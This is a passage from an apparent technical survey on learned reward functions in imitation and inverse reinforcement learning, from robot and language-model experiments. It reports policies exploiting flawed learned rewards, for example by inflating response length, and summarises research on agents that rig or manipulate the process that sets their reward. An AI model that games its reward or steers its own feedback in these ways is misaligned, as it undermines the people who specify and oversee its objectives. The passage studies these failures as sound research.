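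With stored data alone, training can compare the policy's actions with the expert's only in states that the expert reached, so the best guarantee is of order εT². Swamy and colleagues use a simple example to show that a better proof could not remove this limit. In the example, one wrong action at the first step sends the policy over a cliff, and it stays at the bottom for the rest of the attempt. Suppose T is 400 and the policy takes that action 40% of the time but makes no other mistakes. Averaged over the expert's 400 states, its error rate is only 0.4/400 = 0.001, but its expected loss is 0.4 × 400 = 160. When the policy runs, about 40% of its steps are at the bottom of the cliff, and a discriminator can penalise all of them. To bring U down to 0.001, training has to reduce the chance of falling to about one in a thousand, which gives an expected loss of 0.4.

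The same two figures appeared in the earlier comparison between cloning and an expert who supplies corrections. Here the improvement does not require the expert's help, because the discriminator needs only the original demonstrations and the policy's own trajectories. For methods that do consult an expert during training, Swamy and colleagues prove a limit of order εHT, where H is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from a mistake. At the cliff, recovery is impossible, so H is as large as T.

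The better guarantee is harder to achieve in practice. If a task offers three actions at each of 20 steps and every sequence leads to a different outcome, matching the expert over whole attempts means searching 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences, while comparing actions along the expert's path involves only 60 choices. When mistakes are irreversible, running the policy reveals them but does not reduce the harm they do. On some such tasks, the rate of wrong actions has to fall in proportion to 1/T to keep the gap of order T.

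The bounds also describe worst cases. In Swamy and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, behaviour cloning recovered the best policy with enough data. Their method AdRIL, which refits the reward, needed much less data than cloning did on the half-cheetah. SQIL is a better comparison for frozen rewards, because it gives a fixed reward of 1 to the expert's steps and 0 to the policy's own. Swamy and colleagues describe it as a version of AdRIL that never updates the discriminator, which removes the guarantee. In their tests, SQIL's performance collapsed, while AdRIL's did not.

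### Asking a person about the highest scores

VICE labels every visited state as a failure without checking. *VICE-RAQ*, from Singh and colleagues, adds a person who marks a few of the robot's camera images as successes or failures during training. The person can label only a tiny fraction of the images, so the choice of images matters.

The usual rule in active learning, the study of which examples are worth labelling, is to request labels for the examples whose classification is least certain. Singh and colleagues instead request labels for the states with the highest scores. Suppose that in the block-and-box task the classifier gives 0.5 to an image in which the gripper half hides the block, and 0.97 to an image of the block on the rim. The first image is more uncertain, but training is more likely to push the policy towards the second. If the person marks the rim image as a failure, the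 label removes the error that the policy is about to exploit. If the top-scoring image is a real success, the label is still useful, because VICE would have counted that image as a failure.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the three real-robot tasks where their fixed classifier had failed: pushing the mug, draping the cloth and shelving the book. Each task had about 80 success images. The person answered 25 queries for pushing, 50 for draping and 75 for shelving. The table gives success rates over ten trials per task.

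| Reward | Pushing | Draping | Bookshelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Queries alone | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE alone | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ten trials are enough to separate 0% from 100%, but the 60% results are compatible with true rates from about 26% to 88%. Singh and colleagues do not say which negative examples they gave the fixed classifier in these runs. If the examples came from random movement, as in Fu and colleagues' simulations, the classifier had probably seen few near-misses and might have done much better with a better set.

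Some tasks needed the automatic negatives, and others needed the person's answers. Either was enough for draping. On the bookshelf task, 75 answers alone achieved nothing, perhaps because they left too many false positives uncorrected. VICE failed at pushing without the person's answers. Singh says VICE normally needs thousands of success examples, and here it had 80. The answers may have helped as much by supplying new examples of success as by exposing false positives.

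Some robots have done well without either. *SERL* included VICE in its package but used an ordinary binary classifier for the two tasks that needed a reward from images, routing a cable into a clip and moving an object between bins. The policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on each task, after 31 minutes of training for the cable and 105 minutes for the two policies that moved the object back and forth. Training started from 20 demonstrations per task, and the robot worked in areas 20 to 30 centimetres across. As with *PAKT*, it seems people can sometimes anticipate the relevant failures when the robot has little room to find others.

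### Labels without visits

Running a policy takes robot time and can cause damage, unlike learning from stored data. VICE-RAQ took between one and four hours of robot time per task, with a person on hand to answer queries. Some mistakes are also too harmful to make even once. A classifier trained while the policy runs learns that a block on the floor is a failure only after the arm has pushed it off the table. For a car, the same procedure would require leaving the road to test whether the reward discourages it.

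VICE-RAQ combines two things that could be separated: the robot reaches a new state, and someone supplies the correct label for it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, keep the labels and drop most of the visits. Their method, ReQueST, first fits a model of the environment to trajectories from random exploration. Software then searches for an imaginary trajectory τ that maximises

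J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J estimates how informative a label would be, p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the model, and λ controls how realistic the trajectory has to be. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the labels train four classifiers whose average serves as the reward. The cycle repeats until the reward is satisfactory, and a policy acts on the reward only after that.

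The software creates four kinds of trajectory: those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, those on which the four classifiers disagree most, and those least like anything already labelled. The first kind serves the same purpose as the queries in VICE-RAQ.

In one test, a point moved around a square that contained a goal region and a trap. During training it started in the lower left corner, far from the trap. The demonstrations led up and to the right towards the goal, and the first reward model wrongly predicted even higher reward for going further in that direction. So the imaginary trajectories with the highest predicted reward ended in the upper right corner, beyond the goal. The user marked them as neutral, which corrected the error before any policy could exploit it.

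Reddy and colleagues then moved the starting point to the upper right corner, near the trap. ReQueST's reward classified every unsafe state correctly, and its policy never entered the trap. They compared it with rewards learned from labels on real behaviour in the training environment, where the behaviour was either random or chosen to maximise the current reward. Those rewards captured nothing about the trap, and their policies failed about 75% of the time. Correcting a reward only on what the policy does has this weakness because the corrections cover where the policy has been, and a new starting position can take it somewhere else.

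The test was designed to favour ReQueST, which could ask about any position in the square. The user was a program that answered from the true reward. When the starting point stayed the same, labels on real behaviour worked at least as well as ReQueST. However, ReQueST did better on a car-racing game in which nothing changed between training and testing, because the real drives were repetitive and seldom went off the road.

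The experiments only partly support asking about the highest-reward behavior. Reddy and colleagues removed each kind of query in turn. In the square, removing the highest-reward queries made no difference, while removing the uncertain ones hurt. In the racing game, the lowest-reward queries mattered most because they supplied examples of driving off the road. But for the square, they measured accuracy over positions drawn uniformly at random, and a reward can score well on that measure while still having a single large error that a policy would exploit.

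Reddy and colleagues estimated the best performance they could hope for by training a reward on a large stored dataset of 100 expert and 100 random trajectories, without refitting it to the policy's behaviour. Every step in the dataset had a true label, and they balanced the good, neutral and unsafe classes so that rare dangers carried as much weight as ordinary movement. ORIL's classifier is trained only on which set a frame came from, so it would treat every frame in a random trajectory as a negative example, whether it showed empty space, the trap or an accidental visit to the goal.

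The reward can therefore be correct in a state that the policy has never visited. Accurate labels on recordings that include the dangerous states can be enough. Such recordings are easy to obtain in a small square. For a robot arm with a camera, someone would have to know which failures to record, and the argument for letting the policy act is based on the claim that often nobody knows this.

### Successes among the negative examples

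As the policy improves, the refitting loop labels more and more of the policy's successes as failures, which made ordinary GAIL fail in the BabyAI experiments.

Defenders of the loop can reply that the positive examples keep successes from being scored as low as failures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, explains that when GAIL's policy matches the expert, the discriminator can no longer tell them apart and outputs 0.5 everywhere. A success that appears equally often in the positive examples and in the policy's behavior gets 0.5, so it still scores higher than a failure that only the policy produces, which gets 0.

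The reply works only if the policy succeeds in the same way and at the same pace as the expert. In the block-and-box demonstrations, 20% of the frames show the start, 30% the approach and 50% the goal. If a faster policy has 10%, 15% and 75%, the optimal scores are 0.67 for both the start and the approach, and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 0.40 for the goal. Over 400 steps, a robot that never moves would receive a total reward of 267, while one that finishes the task after 100 steps would receive 187. The next update would therefore push the policy to slow down until it matched the expert's timing. Matching frequencies requires this slowing, but that makes the reward a poor one for someone who wants the block in the box quickly.

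VICE avoids this problem because its positive examples show only the finished task. With the same fast policy, the start and the approach score 0, and the goal scores 1/(1 + 0.75) = 0.57. If the goal counts as one kind of state, its score cannot fall below 0.5. But the examples may show the block near the centre of the box, while the policy always leaves it in a corner. A corner that appears in 2% of the examples and 75% of the policy's frames scores only 0.03. A person can correct this by marking the corner as a success. Positive-unlabelled learning reduces the general penalty on successes without identifying which states are successes.

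The final discriminator also poses a problem. If it outputs 0.5 everywhere, it no longer tells a policy what to do. Fu and colleagues' classifier has a form that reduces this problem:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / ( p(s, a) + π(a | s) )

VICE learns p, and π is the current policy's probability of the action. When D reaches 0.5, p equals π, so p is still higher for the actions the policy prefers.

### When the policy can influence its reward

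Once the classifier learns from the policy's behaviour, the policy has some influence over its own reward. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn a reward while maximising it. They acknowledge that a person in the loop can correct exploits as the agent discovers them, but they worry that the person's feedback then becomes something for the agent to optimise.

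Their main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants the highest final reward asks the mother. The child still asks her if doing so lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right, since 10 − 1 is more than 1. Asking the father would avoid this loss under both rewards, so the child accepts a certain loss to steer the result.

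Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the expected learned reward depends on the agent's policy. They call it *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes still allow manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable. The program will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

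In a small grid world, the researchers trained agents on a version of the career example. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Without an answer, it treated each career as equally likely, so it went for the money, expecting a reward of 4.9. Under the doctor reward, this earned −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

GAIL and VICE do not fit this analysis exactly, because in each round the policy trains against the current classifier and gets no credit for how its behaviour will change the next one. The policy therefore influences the reward but has no incentive to steer it. It would have that incentive if it were trained to maximise its total score across many refits, as is the case for an agent that learns its reward during one long life. Human labels can also go wrong without such an incentive. If the classifier scores the block on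 the rim as a success and it also looks like one to the person, the person labels it a success, and that label makes the error harder to remove.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process. The agent maximises the reward that people would have ended up with if some fixed default policy had acted in its place, so its actions can no longer change that reward. In the grid world, where the default was to ask the mother, this removed both the needless questions and the refusal to ask. But the researchers also say that a process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, and that avoiding this requires settling a great deal in advance.

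For a robot, the remedy would remove much of the benefit of refitting, because the classifier would learn from what the default policy would have done, regardless of what the current policy does. If the default policy never leaves the block on the rim, that position keeps its score of 0.97.

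## The view that demonstrations leave the objective undetermined

The most sceptical researchers argue that even if refitting worked perfectly, so that the policy behaved exactly like the expert and found no error in the classifier to exploit, engineers would still not know what the expert was trying to achieve. If the box is the only place to put the block, an expert who wants the block in the box acts the same as one who only wants the table clear. If someone adds a tray beside the box, the second expert might put the block there instead. No number of recordings made without the tray would let engineers determine which expert they had filmed.

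### Which rewards fit the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards fit a given policy when the number of states is finite and the expert is optimal. Let R list the reward of each state, let P_a contain the transition probabilities under action a, and number the actions so that the expert's choice is always a₁. The expert is optimal exactly when every other action a satisfies

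(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every state. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if the expert carries on as usual. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would.

Any constant reward meets the condition, as the all-zero reward does, because it gives all states the same value. Doubling a reward that fits gives another that fits, and so does adding two rewards that fit. To choose among the candidates, early methods took the reward under which the expert outperforms other policies by the widest margin. This excludes constant rewards, but engineers chose this rule, and the expert's real objective may not satisfy it.

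The condition excludes the faulty reward in the block-and-box example. That learned reward was higher for leaving the block on the rim than for putting it in the box, so the expert's own behaviour was not optimal under it. An engineer who knew that the block could balance on the rim could have rejected the reward without new demonstrations. ORIL does not check for this when training its classifier, because the training involves no planning. The sceptical argument concerns rewards that meet the condition but still differ from the intended objective.

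### Harmless differences

Some of these differences do not matter. In *potential-based shaping*, engineers choose any function Φ of the state and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long attempt, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 when the gripper is near the block and 0 elsewhere. Approaching the block adds 9 to the reward. Backing away at the next step subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so a robot gains nothing by moving back and forth.

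*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that no other change except multiplying the reward by a positive number is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment. If a learned reward differed from the true one only by shaping, a policy trained on it would still be right after someone moved the box. The dangerous rewards are those that match the true one in the original environment but in few others.

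### What one environment hides

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards that fit an expert who sometimes chooses worse actions, but chooses them less often the worse they are. A parameter λ sets how random the choices are. If the expert takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the rewards that fit are

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

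where v can be any function of the state. It turns out to be the expert's value function, which the behaviour does not reveal. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 unknown numbers. The policy supplies 300 independent ones, since the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and this leaves 100 free.

The simplest choice is v = 0. The reward is then λ log π(a | s), which rewards the policy for copying the expert's commands regardless of where they lead. Suppose that in some state the expert commands "right" 90% of the time and "left" 10%, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The copying reward is −0.11 for "right" and −2.30 for "left". Another reward that fits the demonstrations is the same for both commands but makes the state on the right worth 2.44 more than the state on the left. If a technician then reverses the motor wiring, so that "right" moves the arm left, the copying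 reward is still higher for "right". Under the other reward, the policy switches to "left" if the state on the right is still worth more.

Cao and colleagues point out that many methods for inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume a short-sighted expert, which amounts to treating v as constant. A second environment can make assumptions about v unnecessary. If engineers know the expert's policy under two discount rates, or under two sufficiently different sets of physical rules, at most one reward fits both, up to an added constant. A known deadline can also be enough, because an expert with one step left cares only about the immediate reward and any final reward. But if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the expert's policies cause large errors in the reward. The result also holds only if the expert chooses actions exactly as assumed.

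*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines when the remaining ambiguity does harm. Its test is whether all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. The table combines its findings with those of Cao and colleagues for the case of unlimited data.

| What engineers observe | What they still cannot determine |
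|---|---|
| Attempts by an optimal expert | Nearly all rewards in states the expert never visits, provided that going there never beats the expert's choice |
| Attempts by an expert who errs in the assumed way | Shaping, how reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action, and rewards the expert could never reach |
| Noisy comparisons between pieces of behaviour | Rewards for impossible transitions |
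| Such an expert's full policy in two sufficiently different environments | An added constant |

The comparisons in the third row reveal so much because the person's assumed error rate depends on how much the two pieces differ in return. If the odds of picking the better piece grow exponentially with that difference, the person picks correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. The size of the difference can therefore be inferred from the error rate, whereas comparisons by a person who never made mistakes would reveal only which piece was better.

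Skalse and colleagues found that most of these ambiguities are harmless when engineers compute an optimal policy and use it in the same environment. This counts against using the sceptical view to explain why a policy exploits the learned reward when the table hasn't changed.

Their result for changed environments is much worse. Suppose that throwing the block lands it in the box 80% of the time and on the floor 20%. A reward of 1 for the box and 0 for the floor averages 0.8 per throw. So does a reward of 0.5 for the box and 2 for the floor, so the expert's behaviour can't show which reward is correct. If a new gripper hits the box only 20% of the time, the first reward averages 0.2 and the second 1.7, so under the second reward throwing becomes more attractive as the throws get worse. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the new environment changes the chances of the outcomes, for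 any chosen average there is a reward that fits the old behaviour and produces that average. The proof needs rewards that depend on the outcome as well as on the state and action. A classifier that gives each state a single score is more constrained, because the floor gets the same score however the block arrived there.

Combining two sources of data always reduces the ambiguity if each rules out rewards that the other allows. But Skalse and colleagues observe that most sources from the same environment leave similar ambiguities, and they recommend recording in several environments. For the robot, 50 demonstrations with the box in different places may reduce the ambiguity more than 500 with it in the same place.

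### A discriminator that has finished its work

Sun and van der Schaar describe imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning alike as matching the expert's distribution of behaviour. Once the match is exact, a discriminator like GAIL's has an optimal score of 1/2 everywhere. This follows from the formula for that score when the distribution of the policy's own states, p_π, equals p_E:

R*(s) = p_E(s) / ( p_E(s) + p_π(s) ) = p_E(s) / ( 2 p_E(s) ) = 1/2 for every state the expert visits

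This reward of 0.5 per step is one of Ng and Russell's constant rewards. Over 400 steps, a policy that completes the task receives a total of 200, and so does one that stays in the starting position, which the expert also visits. The final classifier may therefore contain no information about the task, even though the policy trained with it performs the task perfectly.

If every unlabelled trajectory came from an equally good expert, the optimal score for ORIL's classifier would also be 1/2 everywhere. The classifier avoids this only because its unlabelled data are worse than its demonstrations.

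The score also depends on which unlabelled recordings the laboratory has. In the block-and-box example, start frames make up 60% of the unlabelled data and score 0.25. In a second laboratory with the same demonstrations, where start frames make up 10% of the unlabelled data, they would score 0.67. The learned reward would differ between the two laboratories even though the expert's objective is the same.

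### What people want and how well they plan

The results on identifiability assume that engineers know how the expert turns an objective into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) dropped that assumption. It describes a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Suppose an operator pauses halfway to the box in every demonstration. The operator may want to pause, or may be trying to finish quickly and doing it badly.

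Without any restriction on the planner p, every reward fits every policy, because p could be a rule that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result on *regret*, the loss an observer risks by acting on a guess. In outline, a policy's regret under a reward R is the best possible return minus the policy's return, and its regret under −R is the policy's return minus the worst possible return. The two regrets add up to the full range of returns, so at least one is at least half that range. With rewards between −1 and 1 over 400 steps, the range can be 800. Some reward consistent with the operator's behaviour can then put the robot 400 below the best return, whatever the robot does.

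Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and found three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be:

- a planner that always produces the observed behaviour, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else
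- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the second pair's reward multiplied by −1

Any program for a pair that fits can also generate the behaviour, and only a few more lines of code are then needed to produce any of the three pairs. A sensible pair must specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are, which probably makes its program longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally for this last claim. They cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and ask what short program could predict a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine.

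Critics think this is the weak step, because a sensible account of human behaviour may be very long and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. They add that a similar argument would apply to physics. One could describe the universe by an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Defenders reply that physicists clearly separate laws from starting conditions, while people disagree about which of their own choices are errors.

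Another part of the argument does not depend on the disputed step. If a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Reversing both makes the program only slightly longer, so by this measure an operator who wants the block in the box is hardly simpler than one who wants it anywhere else and always fails. Recordings from more environments do not distinguish the two operators, because the second can fail in every environment.

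Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they err that do not come from watching them. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about what others want. Inverse reinforcement learning methods usually assume that the expert is right on average and makes random errors, which excludes the operator who always fails. Other methods model specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) accept that a model of the demonstrator is needed but consider it practically impossible for a simple one to capture human behaviour fully.

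For a robot arm, it is reasonable to assume that the operator is competent. The engineers chose the operator, explained the task and can discard failed recordings, so they have little reason to think the operator wants the block on the floor. The assumption would be much less safe when learning what someone wants from their spending or driving. But even a competent operator's goal can remain unclear, because an expert who wants the table clear and one who wants the block in the box can both plan perfectly.

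### A reward that is right for the wrong reason

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, looked inside trained rewards to see which features they used. In one experiment, an agent moved around an 11-by-11 grid to reach a goal block that appeared at random in one of two opposite corners. The agent received a reward of 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a network on an expert's attempts, labeled with the correct rewards, to predict the reward from the images before and after each move.

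They then computed *saliency maps*, which show how much the predicted reward changes when each pixel changes slightly. The correct calculation uses the first image to locate the goal and the second to check whether the agent is on it. The network depended almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it predicted 0 if the second image showed a goal block and 1 if it didn't, since the agent hides the goal by standing on it. They tested this with images that never occur in the game. The network predicted a reward close to 1 when they deleted the goal, and about 0 when they showed two goals with the agent arriving at one of them.

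On the original game, the predictions closely matched the true rewards. Michaud and colleagues describe, but did not build, a modified game that would expose the error by adding an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. The agent would get the learned reward by going to that object but would get nothing under the true reward. In a version they did build, with goals in both corners, the network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for everything else. Policies trained on that reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, because reaching a goal still scored highest.

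In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward relied on the score display at the edge of the screen, and its predictions became much noisier when the display was removed. A policy trained on those noisier predictions still scored 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display in place, the scores were 712 and 1,746, so the noisier predictions did not make the shortfall proportionally worse. A saliency map can show that a learned reward depends on the wrong feature, but not whether this will lower the score of a policy trained on that reward.

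These networks learned from correct rewards for every move, so the results do not measure how often discriminators make the same mistake. The underlying cause also applies to discriminators, however. In the expert's attempts, "no goal visible" and "agent on the goal" always occurred together, so correct labels could not separate them. Demonstrations contain the same coincidences, and a discriminator has less information to resolve them because its labels record only where a frame came from. ORIL's unlabelled data might help if they included frames where the goal had disappeared for another reason. Michaud and colleagues had no such frames because all their training data came from an expert.

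### Keeping every reward that fits

One response to the ambiguity is to keep the whole set of rewards that fit and shrink it with further evidence. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal. Let d_k(s, a) be the discounted share of time that demonstrator k spends taking action a in state s. Under a reward r, the demonstrator's shortfall is

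SubOpt(r, d_k) = max_d Σ r(s, a) d(s, a) − Σ r(s, a) d_k(s, a)

where the maximum covers everything a policy could do in the environment. The user declares a limit ε_k on each demonstrator's shortfall, and the method keeps the rewards that respect all the limits:

SubOpt(r, d_k) ≤ ε_k for every k

The rewards are non-negative and add up to 1 over all states and actions, so a user cannot meet the limits by making every reward tiny. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of rewards that meet the limits can shrink but never grow. It certainly shrinks if the new demonstrator's limit is smaller than the share of time they spend on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, divided by the number of pairs already visited. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of the time on other pairs, a limit below 0.2/50 = 0.004 is enough.

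The user declares a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour, and a reward is ruled out if it implies a larger shortfall for any of them. Kim and colleagues proved that the truly optimal behaviour is nearly optimal under the remaining rewards if some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal and has a small limit. The result also holds when all the demonstrators are poor, provided that together they rule out every wrong reward.

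The test of the second situation used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's average shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that fits one reward to all the behaviour at once, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. A serious weakness of this measure is that a constant reward would get a perfect score of 0. The constant reward also satisfies every limit, so it always stays in the set.

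Kim and colleagues therefore choose from the set the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known to be worse. Like ORIL's score, the result depends on the behaviour that engineers pick for comparison. In a second, stricter experiment, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score sequences of tool calls. On average, it ranked the correct sequence above one with at most one error in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for the standard method and 50% for a constant score.

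The declared limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Setting a limit of 0.1 assumes that the demonstrator does nearly as well as anyone could, and no recording can confirm that. When users don't know the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. For large problems, they replace the exact constraints with penalties computed only on stored transitions. An unrecorded state like the rim then has no constraint of its own, so its reward again depends on how the network extrapolates.

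## Whether updating the reward repairs it

Refitting a learned reward could stop a policy from exploiting it during training, and could also produce a reward that engineers can freeze and use to train other policies. Someone who wants a single working robot arm needs only the first benefit, because they can discard the reward after training. Reusing the reward with a new arm, a stronger training algorithm or a different room requires the second. Most experiments measure only how well the original policy performs, so there is less evidence about whether the finished reward can train others.

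### Freezing the reward and changing nothing else

To measure the effect of refitting, researchers have to compare a frozen reward with a refitted one and keep the rest of the training the same. The comparison between VICE and frozen classifiers did not isolate this effect because the two also differed in mathematical form.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran an early test with human preferences instead of demonstrations in the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They fitted a reward model to people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They normally collected new choices throughout training, but in one variant they collected them all at the beginning. In that variant, the policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had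 learned only part of what makes good play, because it was trained only on early clips.

The closest test with demonstrations comes from language models. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, a method that rewards a model for responses that resemble an expert's. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and each response earns a single reward. In the main experiments, the policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model. The expert was a larger model, GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 responses, half for adults and half for children.

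PARED's discriminator receives eight numbers for each response instead of the text: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, five proportions that describe the topic, and the length. It is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has only 44 weights and a constant, few enough that engineers can check what it rewards. The reward is the logarithm of its output. Each of the two audiences has its own discriminator.

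In the frozen runs, the researchers fitted the discriminators once, to the demonstrations and the starting model's responses. In the refitted runs, they fitted them again with each new batch of responses, giving half the weight to the original data and half to the policy's responses from the last 30 steps and the demonstrations for the same prompts. In both cases, the policy trained on its own new responses for 1,250 steps, with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

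The two schedules differed most when training began from a model that had already cloned the demonstrations. With the frozen reward, the average response grew from 574 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. With the refitted reward, it grew from 553 to 648. The discriminator's AUC is the probability that it scores a random held-out demonstration above a random response from the policy, so at 0.5 its scores do not distinguish the two. The AUC ended at about 0.54 with the refitted reward and at 0.076 with the frozen one, which means that under the frozen reward the policy's responses outscored the demonstrations in about 92% of pairs.

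The higher scores did not mean better responses. A separate language model compared each policy's responses with those of the original Qwen model. The cloned model won 79.0% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. Further training with the refitted reward raised this to 85.8%, while training with the frozen reward lowered it to 58.1%, undoing most of the gain from cloning.

The discriminator's weights show that the policy exploited length. With length measured in units of 2,048 tokens, the frozen discriminator for adults had a weight of 2.57 on length and 2.75 on its square. Lengthening a response from 574 to 1,480 tokens therefore adds about 2.4 to the log-odds that it is a demonstration, which multiplies the odds by more than ten. This calculation leaves out the terms that combine length with other features, and some of those terms are negative.

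A learned reward can favor a rare kind of response because of a small difference in how often it appears. Suppose 5% of the demonstrations are long, compared with 2% of the starting model's responses. The optimal discriminator score is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.02) = 0.71 for a long response and 0.95/(0.95 + 0.98) = 0.49 for a short one. A policy trained on this frozen reward gains by making every response long. If engineers then refit the discriminator, giving the old and new responses equal weight as negative examples, 51% of the negative examples are long. The optimal score falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.51) = 0.09 for a long response and rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.49) = 0.66 for a short one.

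Freezing the reward did much less harm when training started from the original model. Response lengths stayed close to those of the demonstrations whether the reward was frozen or refitted. When the judge compared the two trained policies, the one trained with the refitted reward won 53.4% of the decided comparisons, within the margin of error of an even result.

The starting model probably matters because it determines how much the discriminator can learn. At the start of training, the discriminator's AUC was 0.83 for the original model's responses and 0.52 for the cloned model's. When the responses are nearly identical to the demonstrations, the discriminator can learn little except small or accidental differences, much as GAIL's final discriminator has nothing left to distinguish. If the discriminator stays frozen, the policy can then amplify those differences for 1,250 steps.

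### Removing the feature that the policy exploits

Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment with length removed from the discriminator's inputs. The table gives win rates against the original model. The judge rated the runs without the length input in a separate batch, so only the two results in the same row are comparable.

| Starting model | Length included | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
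|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Cloned | Yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original | No | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Cloned | No | 83.7% | 84.6% |

For the cloned model, removing the length feature reduced the gap between the schedules from 28 points to one. This had the same effect as refitting, without requiring new behaviour from the policy. The result supports the view that engineers can repair a classifier with the data they already have.

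The repair was easy because length was one of eight named features. ORIL's classifier takes a camera image, and no single input represents the position of a spare block or the colour of the gripper, so engineers cannot remove a misleading feature just by deleting an input.

The result also suggests that mildly restricting the policy is not enough. Every run penalized the policy for drifting from the starting model, yet its responses still nearly tripled in length under the frozen reward. A stronger penalty might have prevented this, but the researchers did not vary its strength in the comparison.

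These results may not generalise far. The frozen runs used one small model and one set of prompts, with demonstrations from another language model. A single language model judged quality, and such judges can favour particular styles or lengths. The margins of error account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. The difference in length is too large for these problems to explain easily, but it comes from one pair of runs.

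The refitted reward did not make the cloned model more like the expert, either. During training, the measured distance between the features of its responses and those of the demonstrations rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the AUC stayed close to 0.5. This logistic discriminator detects only differences in the averages of the features, their squares and their products, so the policy can move away from the demonstrations in other ways without losing reward. The judge preferred the result in this case, but the engineers could not have inferred that from the low AUC.

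### A discriminator that reads the whole response

The drift towards long responses also appears with a discriminator that reads the text itself. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small "student" models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its written answers alone. Their discriminator D is a copy of the student with an added output that gives each response a score. It minimises

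−log σ( D(teacher's response) − D(student's response) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the teacher's response to a prompt scores well above the student's.

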